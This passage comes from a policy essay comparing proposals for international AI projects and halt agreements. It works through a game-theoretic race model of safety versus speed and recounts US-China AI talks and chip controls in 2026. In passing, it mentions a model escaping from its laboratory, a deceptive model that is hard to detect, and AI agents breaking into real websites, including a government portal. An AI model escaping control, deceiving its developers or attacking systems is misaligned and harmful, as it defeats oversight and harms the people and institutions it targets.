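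Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) would also leave development with companies. The United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and use their control of advanced chips to keep countries outside the agreement from undermining it. Countries would have a practical reason to adopt safety rules, and nobody would have to merge laboratories or share model weights. The plan depends on the United States and its allies keeping their lead in chips, and companies in those countries could still race one another within the rules.

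Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believe that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. If they are right, it matters little who owns the laboratory that builds one, and their draft agreement has a stronger claim to safety than any of the joint projects. The agreement would limit the size of training runs, ban research leading towards superintelligence and track chips to detect cheating. People could keep using existing AI systems. The researchers concede that governments don't yet have the political will for this, and that improved training methods could make the limits less effective.

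### What would make a project safer

A national project could adopt the same tests and security rules as an international one, so an international project is safer only if its members can stop the host from doing something dangerous, or if it replaces programmes that would otherwise have raced each other.

If an American president wanted to release a model that had failed its safety tests, Forethought's full voting rules would prevent the release unless two-thirds of the project's founders agreed. In Belfield's proposal, allies could complain or withdraw. In Bostrom's version, the company and the government could each refuse to release the model, though refusing would put the company at a competitive disadvantage if there were several developers. The halt agreement would address the danger earlier by preventing anyone from training the most dangerous models.

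When members disagree, a two-thirds requirement favours caution if it applies to releasing a model, but favours carrying on if it applies to pausing training. Forethought's plan is cautious about release but leaves training to a simple majority. If a model might cause harm before release, for example by escaping from the laboratory, then starting the most dangerous training runs should also need broad consent.

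An international project meant to replace rival AI projects would help only if those projects stopped. Forethought's ban would apply to the project's members, and Belfield's chip rules would limit non-members only while they could not get good chips elsewhere. Neither plan depends on China joining. A coalition without China could still reduce competition among Western companies, but the pressure to stay ahead of Chinese developers would remain.

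Other features mainly add legitimacy. Seats for more countries, shares of the profits and data centres spread across several continents would make a project fairer, but wouldn't help its engineers detect a deceptive model. Legitimacy may still improve safety indirectly, because governments that benefit from a project have less reason to steal from it or sabotage it. Belfield adds that a joint project would have to tell its members when a training run was starting and how much computing power it would use. The members could pass some of this information on to China, which might find it reassuring. But China might also find an alliance of rich democracies with a monopoly on advanced AI more threatening than one American company.

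International membership also has drawbacks. More partners mean more people and buildings to protect, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that AI companies had not even reached the third of RAND's five security levels. Stopping a determined state requires the fourth or fifth. He also estimates that his plan might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one. That would end the race between them, but it would leave no competitor to expose the project's mistakes, and anyone who gained control of the project would control the most advanced AI.

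| Design | Founders | What they contribute | Who votes | Who holds the weights | Who may build outside | Capability assumed at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's coalition | The US and eight allies | Money, chips, researchers | Members by ownership; the US has 52% | Founders, in encrypted parts | Members only with approval | US frontier companies; allied chip suppliers |
| Belfield's partnership | The US and its allies | Money, chips, researchers, energy | No formal vote for allies; the US decides | The partnership, perhaps also licensed bodies | Anyone, but without the newest chips | US frontier companies; useful allied resources |
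| Blueprint of Abecassis and colleagues | Middle powers | Computing, researchers, data, money | Founders would decide | Founders would decide | Anyone | Some computing and strong researchers |
| CERN for AI | European countries and Canada | €30–35 billion with the EU and companies | Members, partly by investment | The institution and licensed companies | Anyone | Strong research, but no frontier company |
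| Airbus for AI | Middle powers and their industries | Money and industrial skills | Probably the owners | Probably the company | Anyone | Industry able to build and sell models |
| MAGIC | As many states as possible | Funding and a moratorium at home | Left open | The consortium | Nobody, for advanced AI | Power to enforce a moratorium |
| Open global investment | Companies and their host state | Private capital and legal protection | Shareholders, by class of share | The companies | Depends on the version | A frontier company in the host state only |
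| Chips for Peace | The US and its allies | Chips, benefits and regulation | No joint laboratory | Companies | Companies that follow the rules | Control of advanced chips |
| Agreement to halt | The US and China | Limits on their own development | No joint laboratory | Current owners | Nobody above the limits | Ability to verify what others do |

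## Racing, dependence and leaders who keep their lead

Every design for a joint project assumes that at least one state has already developed AI capability worth contributing. Developing that capability can defeat the project's purpose, because it may add a competitor to a dangerous race or succeed so well that the state no longer wants to share. If the state relies on foreign chips and models, the supplier may also be able to halt the work at any time.

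### What an extra competitor does to a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a number *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a winner at 0.6 has a 40% chance of causing one. The payoffs are:

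- 1 for a team that wins without a disaster
- 1 − *e* for a team that loses to a rival whose AI is safe
- 0 for everyone if there is a disaster

The number *e* measures hostility on a scale from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means the race depends more on skill than on cutting corners.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, it loses that much in the races it would have won anyway, which are 1 in *n* when there are *n* equal teams. In return, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by *μ*, and each extra win is worth *e* times the safety level more than losing. The loss and the gain balance when

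*safety = μ ÷ (n × e)*

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.8, two teams choose a safety level of 0.625, so the risk of disaster is 37.5%. A third team that behaves the same way lowers safety to about 0.42 and raises the risk to 58%.

| Risk of disaster | Two teams | Three teams | Four teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.8 | 37.5% | 58% | 69% | 75% |
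| Skill matters twice as much, or hostility is halved | 0% | 17% | 37.5% | 50% |

In an AI race, a fifth team adds much less risk than a third team does. This is somewhat reassuring for a state that enters when several companies are already competing.

The paper finds that the race is more dangerous when teams know how skilled they are. In the two-team case above, the risk rises from 37.5% to about 63% if each team knows its own skill, and to about 59% if it also knows its rival's. A team that knows it is weak can only hope to win by taking fewer safety precautions, and a strong team with a close rival could lose if it is very cautious.

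When every team's skill is known, the leader's safety level can't exceed its lead over the second team divided by *e*. Above that limit, the second team would do better by cutting corners to overtake it. A lead of 0.4 with *e* = 0.8 allows a safety level of up to 0.5, and an entrant that halves the lead lowers the limit to 0.25. An entrant that stays in third place does no harm, but the leader has little reason to offer anything in return for its restraint. The strategy therefore conflicts with its own goal of safety, because a programme that comes close enough to make its owner's threat to compete believable also reduces how cautious the leader can be.

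The percentages only illustrate the argument. In the model, teams compete in one race with one winner, each increase in safety slows a team by the same amount, and losing teams never cause accidents. Real developers can fix faults before releasing their next AI system, and customers may punish a company that releases a dangerous one. But a losing team's AI could escape or be stolen, so the model may understate the harm from an additional laboratory.

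### Whether a careful entrant makes the race safer

Supporters of the strategy would reply that a safe actor differs from other racers because, if it wins, the most powerful AI will come from a developer that took precautions. They are right, but a safe actor may not win often enough for this difference to matter.

If a third team that always chooses full safety joins the two-team race, with its skill drawn from the same range, it wins only about 7% of the time. The other two face more competition and cut their safety from 0.625 to about 0.6. The overall risk is 37%, almost the same as before the careful team entered. If the careful team's skill is raised by half the range, it wins about a third of the races, but the others cut their safety to about 0.49 in response and the risk falls only to 35%.

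An entrant can do more good by changing the conditions of the race. A third team multiplies *n* by one and a half, so hostility (*e*) has to fall by more than a third, from 0.8 to below 0.53 in the example, to leave the race safer than it was with two. The entrant might reduce hostility by promising to share the benefits, provided the others believe it. It could also discover safety methods that slow teams down less and give them away. If safety slowed teams down by a third less, they would choose enough of it to cancel out the effect of the extra competitor.

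Even without such changes, more teams help in one case. When hostility is below about one-seventh and each team knows only its own skill, a third team lowers the risk slightly, because the best of three teams is likely to be more skilled than the best of two. Laboratories in friendly countries might meet these conditions, but the United States and China don't.

A merger is the most reliable improvement, since it reduces the number of competitors. But a state that builds a laboratory in order to merge it later first adds a competitor, and if the negotiations fail, the race is left with an extra team. Cheaper safety methods carry less of that risk, because a state can develop and publish many of them without trying to build the most powerful system.

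### Whom the leader bargained with in 2026

A leader with a large lead can be careful without falling behind, but it has less to gain from sharing control, as the Nash example showed. American policy in 2026 gives some idea of how such a leader uses its position.

At home, the White House negotiated with the companies, and six signed its voluntary accord on outside auditors and internal controls. Allied governments are not parties to the accord and have no vote on the standards, although their citizens use the same models.

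On 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. They did not discuss export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. At a summit in Washington later that week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes that the Chinese statement used "AI", while the American one used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said the leaders had agreed on that wording. The White House promised another meeting by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

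By then, agents made with OpenAI's models had broken into real websites, including an Australian government data portal. If something similar happened between the United States and China, the government whose companies had built the agents would need to explain quickly that it hadn't ordered an attack, and it could use a channel like this to do so. But the two governments would first have to decide which incidents count. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary that draws on people involved in the negotiations, 玉渊谭天 wanted the November talks to define "major risk". It also wanted reporting deadlines and consequences for a government that failed to report.

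The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next formal round of the dialogue was set for 27 November.

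The Americans did not offer to give up any of their technological advantage in return. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China threatened countermeasures to the chip restrictions, though its official account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI.

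These events fit the claim that a leader bargains with those who can hurt it or whose work it needs. China can build powerful models and attack American networks, which most allies can't do, and the companies own the American models. But the United States did sign a supply-chain declaration with nine partners in November, because they make or supply things it needs, and it let Britain resume testing after a few weeks. The allies got supply arrangements and some access, but no share of control.

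China's capability did not win it a share of control either. It got a hotline and a series of meetings, which is some evidence that capability gets a state included in talks. Those talks could also make AI safer without any joint project. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, as saying that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents. American officials said in October that developers must report security incidents, so the domestic bargain may supply part of what the talks with China need.

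### Whether a lead makes talks possible

Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead in AI gives him more leeway to approve discussions with China. A president who feared losing the lead might see any meeting as a trap. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates talks on cooperation.

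If both are right, a wider gap might make negotiations easier, because the leader would feel safe and the follower would stop expecting to win. The race model partly supports this, since a larger lead leaves room for more safety. But a follower that has lost hope of catching up has less to offer, and it may prefer to steal the leader's technology or sabotage its data centres.

Chan and McGuire also expect very little from the talks they describe. Chan thinks a grand bargain or arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, and McGuire said the September summit may already have achieved close to the most the relationship can support. A comfortable lead therefore seems to make a leader willing to exchange warnings and testing practices, which requires little sacrifice. American negotiators in 1946 were also confident in their lead and used it to avoid substantial compromise.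 There is no example from 2026 of the American government offering to share control of its best models.

Xi has made other countries a different offer. In July he urged them to use open-source AI and promised to help developing countries build their capabilities. He later proposed an open-source community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A second supplier gives other countries an alternative to American systems, so an American government that neglects its allies may lose some influence over them. But Xi is mainly offering access, and countries that accept would not get a vote on what Chinese laboratories build next.

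### The case against the middle-power strategy

Middle powers have an additional problem, because much of the capability they might bargain with depends on the United States. The November chip rules showed that a government can restrict computing power even in a data centre outside its borders. A smaller country that lost access would have far fewer options than China, which has the money and engineers to develop its own chips. China has ordered few of the advanced processors that Nvidia may still sell it. Bessent attributed this to China's efforts to build a domestic supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

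Anton Leicht has published the most direct criticism of middle-power governance as a theory of change, meaning an account of how particular actions are supposed to produce a result. As Schwab and colleagues summarise it, his argument has several parts:

- The European Union's AI Act has faltered, with repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement against frontier developers.
- International agreements cannot bind an American government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity.
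- Earlier technology laws influenced foreign companies partly because few politicians paid attention to them, and that is no longer true of AI.
- Countries without a frontier developer suffer AI's disruptive effects but get few of its gains, so their bargaining position is getting worse.

Leicht concludes that these governments should focus on how people use AI within their borders. He thinks trying to restrain frontier developers through domestic law was always of marginal value and is now counterproductive. He also considers the push for technological sovereignty a poorly judged reflex, whether it means regulating American companies from abroad or building a rival to them.

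Chatham House is also pessimistic about coordination, because private companies hold the data on what models can do, the great powers are rivals, and international institutions can't enforce their decisions. According to Schwab and colleagues, it thinks global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where existing institutions provide a foundation.

A narrower objection is that Europe's market power may spread its AI rules less effectively than it spread its data-protection rules. When the European Union passed its data-protection law, many companies rebuilt their systems for every country because it made no sense to run a weaker version elsewhere. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the extra documents only to European customers. Defenders answer that the safety measures in Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI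 apply to the model itself, and that companies that sign the code would probably apply it worldwide because making a separate model for each market would be expensive. This reply is stronger for tests and safeguards built in during training than for disclosure rules.

Schwab and colleagues tested part of the dispute by examining the rules of 20 jurisdictions. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, independent evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the European Union, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost no evaluation body had the power to act on its findings.

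These results support Leicht's description of middle powers as weak, but they don't prove that the weakness is permanent. Governments have rarely tried binding rules on developers, so there is little evidence of what such rules would achieve. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many of the gaps at home before the world agrees on which AI capabilities to prohibit. They think individual middle powers can build the systems that treaties restraining frontier laboratories would need, including incident reporting and model evaluation, but they don't expect these countries to write those treaties.

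Leicht's preferred alternative has a weakness too. He wants allies to sign access deals and make American companies depend on them, so that a cut-off would hurt both sides. But in the same essay, he says that no interdependence or economic incentive truly binds the current administration. If so, access deals might fail when allies most needed them. He still considers these deals the best chance, which is reasonable if the administration sometimes responds to such incentives or if its successor behaves differently.

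### Promising capability in advance

One remedy is for a state to commit its capability to a joint body before it knows whether it will lead. Leicht suggests that members of a middle-power laboratory hand over most of their money, researchers and computing access in a form they couldn't reclaim if they left. Each government would own part of the laboratory but couldn't withdraw its investment early. These terms are meant to stop the United States from luring members away one at a time.

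Leicht's arrangement is self-enforcing only while the project is going well. A government deciding whether to leave should ignore money it can't recover and compare the future value of its share with what the Americans are offering. If the laboratory is close to the frontier, the share may be worth more, but if the project has fallen behind, the share may be almost worthless and the members will leave. Members can also commit some assets more firmly than others. A treaty can place money in a common fund, but it can't make researchers stay, and a host government can still seize a data centre on its territory.

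A leader's promise to share future models is harder to secure. In the race model, a believable promise would lower hostility (*e*), because losing would be less bad. In the two-team example, halving *e* removes the risk. But the winner has to keep the promise just when it no longer needs the others. Depositing money or model weights with the joint body in stages would help, since partners could keep what they had already received. However, the leader would then give up some power with each deposit, which is the concession it is least willing to make.

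### Limiting the work to testing and verification

A state could avoid adding another competitor to the AI race by working only on testing and on tools that verify what others are doing. In one limited sense, publishing a safety method needs no enforcement, because the state can't take the method back. Developers will use it without any agreement if it saves them money or prevents accidents, but they may not use a method that slows them down. Testers would also still need permission to examine a private model.

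In the race model, testers could make a close race more dangerous by publishing comparisons of how capable each laboratory is. A tool that confirms a data centre is keeping within agreed limits can avoid this problem, because it need not reveal how well the owner's models perform. The concern also applies only to a race without an agreement. Once states have agreed on limits, they need information to detect cheating.

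### Making restraint conditional

The third possibility is for a state to hold back as long as others do. This arrangement can be self-enforcing if each side prefers mutual restraint to a race and can resume work when the other cheats.

Suppose two states each get 3 units of benefit a year while both hold back, or 1 a year if both race. A state that races secretly gets 5 a year until the other notices, after which both race for good. If cheating is detected after one year, keeping the agreement is worthwhile for a state that values each year at least half as much as the one before. If detection takes two years, the state must value each year at least about 71% as much as the one before. Better verification therefore makes the agreement safer without adding formal punishment. But if one year of cheating gives a state a decisive lead, the other state would resume racing too late to catch up.

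The American and Chinese understanding on military AI could last, because neither government wants a machine to start a war on its behalf. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has also sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents, so each side has a reason to let human control become a formality. The incident channel is easier to sustain, because a government whose companies have lost control of an agent benefits from warning the other side before it retaliates, at least when the other side is likely to discover the intrusion anyway.

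Conditional restraint works better between two states with active programmes than between a leader and a follower. A middle power could promise not to build a frontier laboratory as long as the United States guaranteed it access to American models. But the United States could cut off that access in a day, while the middle power would need years to build a laboratory in response. It could shorten the delay by keeping sites, researchers and a smaller model ready, but it would then have to pay for much of the capability it had promised not to use.
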